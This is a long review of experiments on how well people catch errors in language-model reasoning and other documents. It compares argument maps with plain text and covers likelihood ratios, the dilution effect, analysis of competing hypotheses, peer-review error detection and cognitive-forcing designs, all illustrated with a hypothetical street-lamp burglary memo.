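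People noticed that something was wrong in 92–96% of the flawed explanations, whatever the format. The study's design probably made this easy, because someone who had just read a sound solution to the same problem could notice a different number in the next version. A councillor checking a single memo would not have another version to compare it with.

Even people who found the faulty step often didn't understand what was wrong with it. Of the 109 times people located the error, they chose the right description of it only 43 times. With Plan-and-Solve, none of the 12 people who found the step described the error correctly.

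There was little sign that structured formats show readers which steps matter most. Lim and colleagues asked people which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement was low for every format, and people agreed less about the three formats built on plans, subquestions or templates than about plain text.

### The same reasoning as text or as a map

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) controlled the content much more tightly in *GRAPHIONALE*. Their program, also called Graphionale, has GPT-5.4 build an argument map, then produces a written and a graphical version from it. The written version has headings and bullet points, like an ordinary chatbot answer. In the graphical version, each box contains a short phrase, and pointing at the box shows the full sentence. Readers can also collapse branches.

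The instructions told the model to give every premise its own arrow, so these maps don't group premises that depend on each other.

The 204 participants were US online workers, and each saw one version and one type of puzzle. In the easier verbal puzzles, they read a list of where people had seen someone during the day and worked out when that person could have gone to the park. In the harder ones, they used clues to put seven objects in order or followed a series of swaps. In the visual puzzles, they worked out which panel was missing from a grid of shapes that followed hidden rules.

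Each person did 15 puzzles. They answered each one alone, then read the model's reasoning and could change their answer. For five of the puzzles, the researchers had told the model to justify a wrong answer, rather than planting an error at a particular step. In a separate sample of such explanations, half contained a faulty inference, 43% contained false or invented evidence, and 17% left out evidence that mattered.

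The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each measure was with the map than with text. Error correction is how often people chose the right answer after seeing a wrong explanation. A good decision is one in which people accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one.

| Effect of the map | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | −14.4 | No clear change |
| Error correction | +12.7 | −23.3 |
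| Under-trust | No clear change | +18.6 |
| Good decisions overall | No clear change | −16.5 |

The map lowered over-trust by 20 points and raised error correction by 18 points on the hard verbal puzzles, but did not help on the easy ones. However, each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong explanation, and a direct test of whether difficulty changed the map's effect on good decisions was inconclusive.

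The model was right in ten of the 15 puzzles, so even a large improvement on the other five raises the total only a little. The published estimates imply that the map raised the share of good decisions on verbal puzzles by only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The map would matter more where wrong answers are more common or do more harm.

On the visual puzzles, participants did worse with the map at both levels of difficulty. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the map and the evidence. A box in the map can hold a clue from a verbal puzzle, which is already a sentence, but it can only describe the sizes of shapes in a picture, so the reader has to look back at the picture to check it. Participants asked for highlights on the picture. Those with the map also spent less time on each puzzle than those with text, 28 seconds compared with 37.

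The lamp memo is written in words, but it has some of the same difficulty. A box that reads "burglaries fell from 120 to 90" describes a police table that the map doesn't show, so the reader still has to open the table to check the numbers.

The map's benefit on verbal puzzles also depended on how much the reader enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Before the experiment, participants completed a short questionnaire in which they rated statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun." The map lowered over-trust by about 20 points among people who scored high on need for cognition, but made no clear difference among those who scored low.

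Across both types of puzzle, people who scored higher on enjoyment of thinking were also more likely to reject correct answers when they had the map. Part of the effect may therefore be a lower threshold for doubting the model rather than better judgment. The comparison of high and low scorers was exploratory, but it suggests that a map is least useful to readers who are least inclined to check.

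### Why the experiments disagree

| | Zhou and colleagues | Lim and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | School mathematics | Mathematics, factual questions and puzzles | Verbal or visual puzzles |
| Interactivity | Every layout except plain text | None | Map only |
| Content | Same steps, with extra aids in the interactive layouts | Written separately for each format | Same statements in both versions |
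| Participants | 125 undergraduates | 50 students | 204 online workers |
| Formats per person | One | Six | One |
| Flawed items | 9 in 10 | Just under half | 1 in 3 |
| Measure of success | Judging the solution and naming the faulty step | Avoiding false alarms and naming the faulty step | Rejecting a wrong answer and choosing the right one |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the experiments compared different things. Lim's results suggest that adding a plan or a template to written reasoning can make an error harder to locate. They don't contradict the good results for graphs, because Lim's participants never saw a diagram. Zhou's graph and Wang's map rearranged steps that the plain text also contained, and both helped when the steps could be written as short statements or calculations.

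The rates can't be compared across experiments. People located 66% of errors in plain text in one experiment and 95.5% in another, but Lim's participants saw the same problem six times and looked for only two kinds of planted error. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable, especially in Wang's, because the map and the text made the same claims.

Even that experiment doesn't separate the effect of the map from the effect of its interactive features. Readers could fold branches and reveal sentences one by one, which may have led them to go through the reasoning more slowly, although map readers spent no more time than text readers on the verbal puzzles. To find out which part helps, an experiment would need to compare a static diagram, an interactive diagram, and text with similar interactive features.

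The studies also defined success differently. Wang's participants had already given their own answer, so they could reject the model's reasoning by keeping that answer, without finding the flaw. The researchers assigned people to versions at random, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the map's advantage on verbal puzzles. People using the map made better decisions about wrong answers on those puzzles, but this doesn't show that they could say what was wrong with the reasoning.

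### People often prefer a format that serves them worse

In Wang's experiment, people's ratings were almost the reverse of their results. On verbal puzzles, people given the map were 0.76 points less satisfied on a seven-point scale than those given text, and they found the map harder to use. On visual puzzles, where the map worsened results, people given the map were 0.74 points more satisfied and found the reasoning more helpful.

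Lim's results point in the same direction, but less strongly. Plan-and-Solve won the overall vote by 13 to 11, so it practically tied with plain text and Least-to-Most, even though people were much worse at locating errors in it than in plain text. Their answers to narrower questions were more accurate. Plain text got the most votes for making errors easy to detect, and Least-to-Most got the most for showing where the reasoning went wrong. People did locate errors best in these two formats, although Least-to-Most also produced the highest false-alarm rate.

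Researchers had seen this gap before chatbots became common. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether a plate of food was more than a certain percentage fat. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time, and explained it either by listing the main ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar plates. Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the lists. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates and only 48% with the lists.

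Giving readers the format they prefer may not help them find errors. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) compared three ways of explaining an AI agent's decisions. People preferred explanations in words to decision trees, which are diagrams of branching rules, but they made fewer mistakes in a row with the trees. People who favoured a particular format did not perform best with it.

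Zhou's experiment is a partial exception. The graph had the highest accuracy and the highest satisfaction ratings, but participants rated interactive text highest as a way to study mathematics in future. Each person used only one layout, so no one compared the layouts directly.

Effort is the usual explanation for the gap, but it can't fully explain Wang's results. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that their participants found the ingredient lists tiring to examine, so they accepted the AI's advice and assumed it was competent. Wang's participants, however, found the map more demanding than text on both types of puzzle and disliked it on only one.

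People may also rate the map low because they blame it for the errors it helps them see. On verbal puzzles, 23% of those with the map linked their confidence in the map to whether the AI's reasoning was correct, compared with 6% on visual puzzles. One participant stopped trusting the AI after finding a mistake, which is reasonable, but a mistake by the AI is a poor reason to give the map a low rating.

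User ratings are therefore an unreliable way to choose a checking tool. A company that chose between Wang's two versions by user satisfaction would have used text for the verbal puzzles and maps for the visual ones, which would have been the wrong choice both times. Ratings do help predict whether people will keep using a tool, which matters because a tool can only help people who use it. But to find out whether a tool helps its staff find errors, a council would have to test it on both sound memos and memos with planted errors.

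### Can puzzles stand in for a real analysis?

Puzzles are convenient for experiments because each has one right answer and everything needed to find it is on the page. If a model's reasoning leaves out one of the swaps in a puzzle, the reader can find it in the question. But a reader of the lamp memo can't find the missing figures for other districts in the memo or in any map drawn from it. Zhou's participants each saw only one solution with a missing step, and Lim's saw none with a planted omission, so we can learn little from these experiments about the omissions that matter most in a real analysis.

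A mistake in a puzzle also usually makes the answer wrong, but a mistake in an analysis may only weaken its conclusion. Two councillors could agree on every fact in the map and still disagree about whether a 25% fall in burglary would be worth the cost of the lamps, and researchers couldn't score either as wrong. They could instead score whether each councillor noticed that the memo lacked a comparison with other districts, which would measure how well people review an argument without requiring one correct decision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles leave out ambiguity and trade-offs between values.

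Length is another difference, since Zhou's solutions had only four to seven steps. Even with puzzles, about one in six of Wang's participants who used the map for verbal reasoning complained about its branches. When the researchers were designing the program, one person asked for at most four layers with no more than five boxes in each, or 20 boxes in total. A map of a whole report would probably be too large to read, and a smaller one would depend on the model to choose which claims to include.

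Results may not carry over even between similar tasks. In another part of the nutrition study, 183 people saw the same plates of food with nearly the same explanations, but predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own. They did equally well with both kinds of explanation, and most preferred the similar plates to the lists. Both results differ from those of people who made their own decisions. Logic puzzles and policy reports differ much more than these two tasks do, so results from the puzzles may not apply to the reports.

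The most important difference for a non-expert reviewer is whether she can check the steps. Undergraduates can do school arithmetic, and Wang's participants could compare each claim with the clues. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could not verify the answer. Seeing either the model's reasoning or an explanation written after the answer made them more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct. The experiment did not compare maps with text, but a clear map of claims that the reader can't check might well have the same effect.

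The puzzle experiments are therefore most relevant to inferences between claims that the reader can understand and compare, such as the step from a fall in burglary to a claim about its cause. They offer much less evidence about finding missing facts, checking technical premises or judging the overall strength of a long argument. A better test would give people reports on an unfamiliar subject, along with the sources, and record whether a map helps them find what the reports left out.

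## Can readers tell which evidence bears on the conclusion?

A reader who has put the lamp memo's claims in a table or a map still has to decide how much each one supports the conclusion. The wording rules for argument maps help her see that the power saving is off the subject, but they don't help her spot evidence that is on the subject and still proves little, such as a fall in burglary that happened in every district. For that, she needs a definition of relevance that goes beyond shared words.

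### The likelihood ratio

Evidence is relevant to a conclusion if it would be more likely, or less likely, to turn up when the conclusion is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the conclusion is false

A reader can then update her opinion by multiplying the odds she gave the conclusion beforehand by this ratio:

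new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the conclusion, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it. When the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence leaves the odds unchanged and does nothing to distinguish the conclusion from its alternative (Crupi, 2009).

Suppose the councillor has no idea whether the new lamps cut burglary in Eastside, so she starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The probabilities in this table are guesses, but only the ratio between them matters:

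| Evidence | Probability if the lamps cut burglary | Probability if they did not | Ratio | Her new opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamps use 40% less power | 30% | 30% | 1 | 50% |
| Burglary fell in Eastside (she knows nothing about other districts) | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| Burglary fell in Eastside (she knows it fell everywhere) | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 51% |

The same fall in burglary has a ratio of 3 in one row and about 1 in the next. Once she knows that burglary fell everywhere, she would expect a fall in Eastside with or without the lamps. The size of the fall may count against the lamps, because if they had worked, burglary should have fallen further in Eastside than elsewhere, and it fell by the same amount.

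Readers can easily consider only how likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were true, and forget how likely it would be if the conclusion were false. "If the lamps worked, burglary would fall, and it did fall" sounds like a good argument even though it leaves out how likely burglary was to fall anyway. *Illusory Diagnosticity and Preference Hierarchy Under Numerically Opaque Stimulus Conditions* (Anderson and Doherty, 2023) reports three studies in which people comparing two hypotheses tended to seek information that could not distinguish between them.

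The councillor can estimate both halves of the ratio for burglary because she knows roughly how crime figures behave. She can't do this for a technical question, such as whether a drug that lowers ferritin is safe, because she can't guess how often unsafe drugs lower it too. She can still use the ratio to work out what to ask a doctor.

### Does irrelevant material change people's conclusions?

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change a judgement. In 1981, the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported that it often does. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, describe one of their examples. People who learned only that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week made confident predictions about his grades. People who also learned something useless, such as how many plants he kept, made more moderate predictions. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.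 The original explanation was that people judge by resemblance, and a lazy student who keeps plants and plays tennis looks less like the typical student with bad grades.

Tetlock and Boettger tested whether people would resist dilution if they expected to have to justify their judgements. They gave 160 students descriptions of a student or a psychotherapy patient, some of which contained irrelevant details such as "Robert describes himself as a cheerful person". In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these details worthless for the prediction. Students who expected to justify their predictions diluted them more than the others did. They also responded more to extra information that was relevant, so expecting to justify their predictions made them use more of the information without making them better at choosing what was relevant. A councillor who has to defend her decision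 at a public meeting might likewise give the power saving more weight than one who does not.

However, the basic effect may not be reliable. *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test of student grades with 796 people and a plan registered in advance, and found no dilution. Tetlock and Boettger had only ten people in each condition. The choice of irrelevant details may also matter. *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* (Peters and Rothbart) found in two experiments that irrelevant details changed predictions by making the person seem more or less typical of the group. A detail that fits the stereotype of a lazy student could therefore strengthen a prediction of bad grades.

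Where dilution does occur, a warning doesn't seem enough to prevent it. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Kemmelmeier, 2004) reports three experiments with 259 people, some of whom were told to distinguish useful from useless information. This instruction did not reduce dilution. The effect disappeared only when people removed the useless items before judging. For the lamp memo, this would mean crossing out the sentence about power and rereading the rest, instead of just noting mentally that the sentence is irrelevant.

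A reader who crosses out irrelevant evidence can remove the wrong item. The burglary figures for other districts aren't about Eastside, so a hasty reader might delete them, although they are the best evidence against the memo. She can avoid this mistake by checking the likelihood ratio, because similar falls elsewhere are much more likely if the lamps made no difference than if they worked.

People may also give weight to irrelevant details because speakers in ordinary conversation usually mention things for a reason. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005) reports an experiment in which people judged a product from positive or negative information. Useless information diluted their judgements, but not when the experimenters gave them reason to doubt that the normal rules of conversation applied. This conflicts with Kemmelmeier's results, which did not support the conversational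 explanation. If that explanation is right, readers of model output might do better not to assume that every sentence has a purpose. A model may mention the power saving only because articles about street lamps usually do.

Padding in a model's answer is rarely as obviously irrelevant as a detail about a student's houseplants. In a master's thesis on hiring, Seth (2022) found that people ignored plainly irrelevant information about candidates but changed their rankings in response to information that only seemed relevant. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that readers could find the power saving, which is at least about the lamps, harder to ignore than a remark about the weather.

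Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident in a model's answers, while the dilution effect makes judgements less extreme. These results may not conflict, because the tasks differed. People in the dilution experiments drew their own conclusions from the evidence, whereas Steyvers's participants judged whether the model was right and may have taken length as a sign that it knew the subject. Longer explanations can also contain more relevant steps, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of padding.

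There is little direct evidence on whether readers can spot irrelevant steps in a model's reasoning. Neither Park and colleagues nor Lim and colleagues planted such steps. Researchers could test this by inserting true but irrelevant sentences into sound analyses and asking readers which sentences they could delete without weakening the conclusion. Until someone does this with ordinary readers, we have to rely on studies of people who weigh evidence without a model.

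### Comparing explanations in a matrix

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure for deciding which of several explanations best fits the evidence. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that a US government handbook called it "highly effective" without citing any evidence.

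The version they tested has eight steps:

1. List all the possible explanations.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Working along one row at a time, rate how well the evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the explanations.
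5. Add up the negative ratings in each column and ignore the positive ones. The explanation with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few important items meant something different.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name things to look out for that could change them.

The councillor might think of three explanations for the lower burglary count in the lamp memo: the lamps deterred burglars, burglary fell for some other reason, or the police recorded less of it. She has also looked up the figures for other districts.

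| Evidence | The lamps cut burglary | Burglary fell for another reason | The police recorded less of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count fell from 120 to 90 after the lamps went up | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The lamps use 40% less power | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The count fell just as much in districts without new lamps | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In step 4, she crosses out the first two rows because each has the same rating in every column, which leaves only the row she added. The crossed-out rows contain all of the memo's own evidence, so nothing in the memo favours the lamps over the other two explanations.

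The third column could also lead her to the change in the counting rule, which she missed when she labelled the claims and mapped the argument. If she suspects that the police recorded less burglary, she has a reason to read the notes to their figures. But ACH doesn't supply that explanation, and she might never think of it. For step 8, she could plan to check insurance claims for burglary. The police rule doesn't affect those claims, so if they also fell, the third explanation would become less likely.

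The scoring in step 5 is harder to defend. Suppose one explanation has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second wins, −1 to −2, although the evidence barely supports it. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's work on falsification. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but few single facts could refute a claim about a particular event, such as whether these lamps deterred burglars.

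The totals can also depend on how freely someone uses the rating of −2. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items count mildly against explanation A and that three count more strongly against B. All three give A a total of −5. One rates each item against B as −2, for a total of −6, and so ranks A first. Another reserves −2 for extreme cases, gives B −3 and ranks B first. The third gives B −5, which is a tie. (The article states the first two rankings the wrong way round.)

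### Testing the matrix on intelligence analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day of training in ACH and then had to use it. The others could use any approach and took the training afterwards.

The task was to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population: Acanda 5%, Bango 20%, Conda 30% and Dengo 45%. They also had 12 facts about the man and knew how common each was in every tribe. For example, he was under 40, like 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango. If the facts are independent, the correct probabilities are 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

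The analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each tribe and rated how useful each clue was. Mandel and colleagues compared these ratings with how much each clue should improve a guess. Without any clues, the best guess is Dengo, which is right 45% of the time. Knowing whether the person is under 40 raises the accuracy to 58.5%, but knowing whether they use social media leaves it at 45%.

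Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written working. The main results of the two articles are:

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Took usefulness into account in their working | 80% | 32% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
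| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

The first three differences are statistically clear, but the other three could be due to chance. Analysts who used ACH were much better at telling which clues were useful, but they were no more accurate. There are signs that ACH made them slightly worse. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, since the man belonged to exactly one tribe, and the ACH group's totals exceeded that by more. Both groups did badly. Picking numbers at random would have given an average error of 33 points.

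The written working also shows that few of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH as designed. Only five counted just the evidence against each tribe, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. In the untrained group, 16 of the 25 also drew a matrix, so the experiment mostly tested the training and the scoring method rather than the effect of using a matrix.

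Dhami and colleagues found that 60% of the group trained in ACH checked whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed, compared with 4% of the others. But only the ACH group had been told to do this, and the check did not make them more accurate.

### A test with less tidy evidence

Real evidence rarely comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, six cases about graffiti. For each case, participants had to decide whether the suspect was a gang member or a street artist, using a background check that made one answer "likely" or "highly likely" and statements from two informants, with ratings for reliability.

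Participants turned each of these descriptions into a probability before they saw the cases. The cases had no correct answers, so Karvetski and Mandel tested whether each person's judgements were consistent with one another and with the probabilities that person had given. People who used ACH did no better than people who used no particular method. The ACH group's answers to two versions of a case with the roles reversed differed by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the other group, and the difference between the groups was of borderline statistical significance. The ACH group had only a one-slide introduction to the method and instructions at each step, so the experiment is weak evidence about people with long practice.

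Karvetski and Mandel's study shows how people can misjudge relevance when they use an analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) matrix. If an informant is right half the time, his statement that the suspect is a street artist has a likelihood ratio of 1 (0.5 ÷ 0.5), so it is worthless as evidence. If he is right 95% of the time, the ratio is 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05). People using ACH gave worthless statements about 30% of the weight of perfectly reliable ones. At that rate, three worthless informants could almost cancel out one perfectly reliable informant. Karvetski and Mandel did not measure this in the group that did not use ACH, so people may make the same mistake without it.

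### Why spotting useless evidence may not help

Besides knowing which evidence is relevant, the reader needs the old odds in the formula above, and ACH has no step for them. In the tribe task, someone who weighed all 12 clues perfectly but ignored the sizes of the tribes would have put Acanda first, at 36%, and Conda second, at 33%. Acanda is actually the least likely of the four, because only one person in 20 belongs to it. The ACH group was much less likely to use the tribes' sizes, so their better grasp of the clues could easily have failed to improve their answers.

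For the lamp memo, the old odds depend on how often new street lamps have reduced burglary elsewhere. The councillor could look for a review of trials in other towns. If lamps rarely cut burglary by a quarter, she should doubt the memo's claim before she examines its evidence.

The reader also has to combine the evidence correctly. ACH counts each item as −2, −1 or 0 when adding up the scores, which loses much of the information about its strength. Being under 40 is nine times as common among the Conda as among the Bango, while wearing traditional clothing is only 1.2 times as common, but so few scores leave little room to record that difference. Mandel and colleagues speculate that rating one row at a time draws attention to each piece of evidence and away from the overall case for each explanation. Among analysts who did not use ACH, those who rated the clues more accurately also gave more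 accurate probabilities, but there was almost no such connection in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues had not predicted this and recommend repeating the test.

Readers may also count overlapping evidence twice. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see. Similarly, a model might support a claim about burglary with police figures and a newspaper article that copied them. Both are relevant, but readers should count them as one piece of evidence.

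If someone's probabilities for competing explanations add up to more than 100%, she can easily correct part of the error by dividing each by the total. In the tribe task, this would have reduced the average error from 23 points to 13. Some of that improvement is automatic, since a similar adjustment to random numbers reduced their error from 33 points to 21.

### Thinking of the alternatives

The councillor made the most progress on the lamp memo by thinking of other explanations for the fall and then looking for evidence that could distinguish between them. These experiments left out those steps. The analysts were given all four tribes and all 12 clues, and the graffiti cases came with two possible answers. The poor results for ACH are a good reason not to trust its scores, but they don't show whether listing alternatives helps a reader notice what a text has left out.

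Dhami and colleagues describe two small studies of related questions. In an experiment by Lehner and colleagues with 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias among those with no experience of analysis but not among experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with. In a study of 20 students by Murukannaiah and colleagues, some used ordinary ACH and others used a version that also had them give the premises behind each conclusion and consider critical questions about them. The second group stated their assumptions more explicitly and considered the possibilities more completely. Neither study is large enough to settle much, but both included inexperienced people, who are closer to most readers of model output than trained analysts are.

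Dhami and colleagues recommend considering the opposite, a simpler exercise with better experimental support. In a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston, people became less inclined to dismiss unwelcome evidence when they imagined how they would have responded if it had pointed the other way. The councillor can try this by supposing that burglary in Eastside had risen from 90 to 120 after the lamps went up. She would probably ask whether burglary had risen in other districts too, and whether the police had changed how they counted it, rather than conclude that brighter lamps attract burglars.

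## Do checklists, small tasks and several reviewers catch more?

The councillor can imagine the opposite result on her own. An organisation can also give every reviewer the same list of questions, divide an argument into small tasks, or ask several people to read the same text. Few researchers have tested these ideas on text written by language models. Scientific journals relied on reviewers long before language models existed, and one journal has planted errors to see how many of them reviewers find.

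### What journal reviewers miss

In the 1990s, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the BMJ, a British medical journal, was about to publish. They sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 responded. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, reported in *Peer review* that the median reviewer found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The full article, *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), tested whether reviews improve when reviewers have to sign their comments or don't know who wrote the paper. Neither change made them find more errors.

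*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a larger trial of training at the same journal. Reviewers received three papers several months apart, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. After the first paper, one group attended a full day of training, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group got neither.

On the first paper, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors on average, or 29%, according to a later analysis by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. The 2004 article gives the averages for the other two papers:

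| Major errors found, out of nine | Second paper, two to three months after training | Third paper, about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| One-day course | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

Training therefore helped reviewers find at most one more of the nine errors. By the third paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for earlier scores. The untrained reviewers had caught up a little, though the trained ones had not got worse. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, estimates the benefit at about half an error, apparently using the results for the third paper.

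Some errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often noticed that a trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Schroter and colleagues (2008) warn editors especially about errors concerning a study's context.

These averages may understate what the reviewers could have found, because some may have stopped once they had enough reasons to reject the paper. The published summaries also don't give false-alarm rates. Even so, medical research reviewers missed, on average, about two-thirds of the major errors in the kind of paper they were used to reading, so a councillor should not expect to find everything wrong with a memo in one reading.

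### Checklists and prompted questions

A checklist gives readers the same questions to ask about every text. It could remind a reader of the lamp memo to ask about other districts, but she could also tick "alternatives considered" without considering any. Van Gelder reported this kind of box-ticking among people who graded intelligence documents.

Cochrane found two trials, covering 421 manuscripts, in which journals emailed reviewers reminders to check the items on a reporting checklist. The share of items reported adequately was only two percentage points higher with the reminders, a difference that could be due to chance. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* mentions a trial of a stronger measure, an additional review based on reporting guidelines. The papers in that trial may have improved slightly, but the evidence was not conclusive.

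Reporting checklists also test completeness more than reasoning. A paper can describe in full how researchers assigned patients to treatments, even if they assigned them badly. The lamp memo could pass the check "Does it state its assumptions?" by adding "We assume burglary would otherwise have stayed level." A question such as "What happened to burglary in districts without new lamps?" is harder to answer with a tick, because the reader has to supply a figure or admit that she doesn't have one.

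In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompting people with questions about model output. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as tidying the minutes of a city council meeting. For each task, people saw a plan by GPT-4o and a draft that followed it. Two plans were sound, and the others had a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

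One group had to choose a step and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers compared with the planted errors.

People asked about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people asked the what-if question missed the most. Only these two groups differed clearly in missed errors, so the experiment doesn't firmly show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. But participants considered the what-if question more helpful.

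A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this, but Ghosh and colleagues may have swapped accurate and inaccurate answers in it. It ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results and shows people doing better on the flawed plans, although they actually did worse. In the analysis as reported, the odds of accurate feedback are less than half as high with the assumption question as with no question. If the answers were swapped, the adjusted result favours the assumption question even over no question.

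GPT-4o had also written a list of possible assumptions for people to choose from, although they could write their own. For the lamp memo, including "burglary would otherwise have stayed level" in the list would show readers the weak step, while omitting it could draw their attention away from that step.

### Breaking an answer into parts

In *Criticality*, Chang, Srinivasan and Palani (2026) describe a program that builds such questions into the answer. The user enters a question and uploads a report, and a model works through purpose, key questions, assumptions, points of view, concepts, a comparison of options, conclusions and implications. The user can correct each part before the model writes the next. Coloured icons show how each part rates on nine standards, including clarity, relevance and logic.

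The program also searches the uploaded report for passages that support or contradict each assumption. If it finds contradicting passages or too little support, it switches the assumption off and leaves it out of later parts of the analysis unless the user switches it back on. In the designers' example, a student choosing a career sees that the program has switched off an assumption about how fast he can learn technical skills. He opens the contradicting passage, decides that his situation is different, and switches the assumption back on.

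Thirteen people used both Criticality and ChatGPT 5 Pro to make decisions based on documents, then wrote a justification for each decision. Raters who didn't know which program a person had used gave higher marks to the justifications written with Criticality. This is encouraging, but the study included no planted errors, so it didn't measure how many people would catch. A program that supplies assumptions, evidence and implications under separate headings could easily help people write a fuller justification without helping them notice a false premise.

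Like PaperTrail, the program can only use the documents it has. If it had only the police figures for Eastside, it might help by switching off the assumption that burglary would have stayed level, but the councillor would still have to find the figures for other districts herself.

### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a recommendation. The most direct way is to make them commit to their own answer before they see the model's. Other designs delay the recommendation or show it only when people ask for it.

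Buçinca and colleagues tested all three designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the comparison conditions, people either saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately or got no help from it.

| Right ingredient picked | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
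|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

When the AI was wrong, the three forcing designs together more than tripled the share of right answers and reduced over-trust from 64% to 48%. But people without any AI still did much better on these questions. The designs did not differ clearly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than a 30-second wait.

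Forcing also made almost no difference to the overall score. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people picked the correct ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its explanation at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. This loss largely offset the gain on questions where the AI was wrong.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measured both effects directly. About 400 people answered LSAT reasoning questions and estimated quantities in pictures, such as the number of jellybeans. They gave an answer, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then change their answer. Some saw ordinary advice, some saw the reasoning without the final answer, and some saw ordinary advice followed by a reminder to verify it. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. Advice counts as good if it would have improved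 that answer. For the estimates, any move towards the advice counts as following it.

| | Followed bad advice | Followed good advice |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT, ordinary advice | 56% | 66% |
| LSAT, answer withheld | 37% | 58% |
| LSAT, reminder added | 44% | 71% |
| Estimates, ordinary advice | 85% | 91% |
| Estimates, answer withheld | 57% | 67% |
| Estimates, reminder added | 78% | 91% |

Committing first did not protect people very well. On the LSAT questions, those who saw ordinary advice still followed it more than half the time when it was bad. Withholding the answer made people less likely to follow bad advice on both tasks, but on the estimates it also made them much less likely to use good advice. Use of good advice also fell on the LSAT questions, from 66% to 58%, but that drop could be due to chance.

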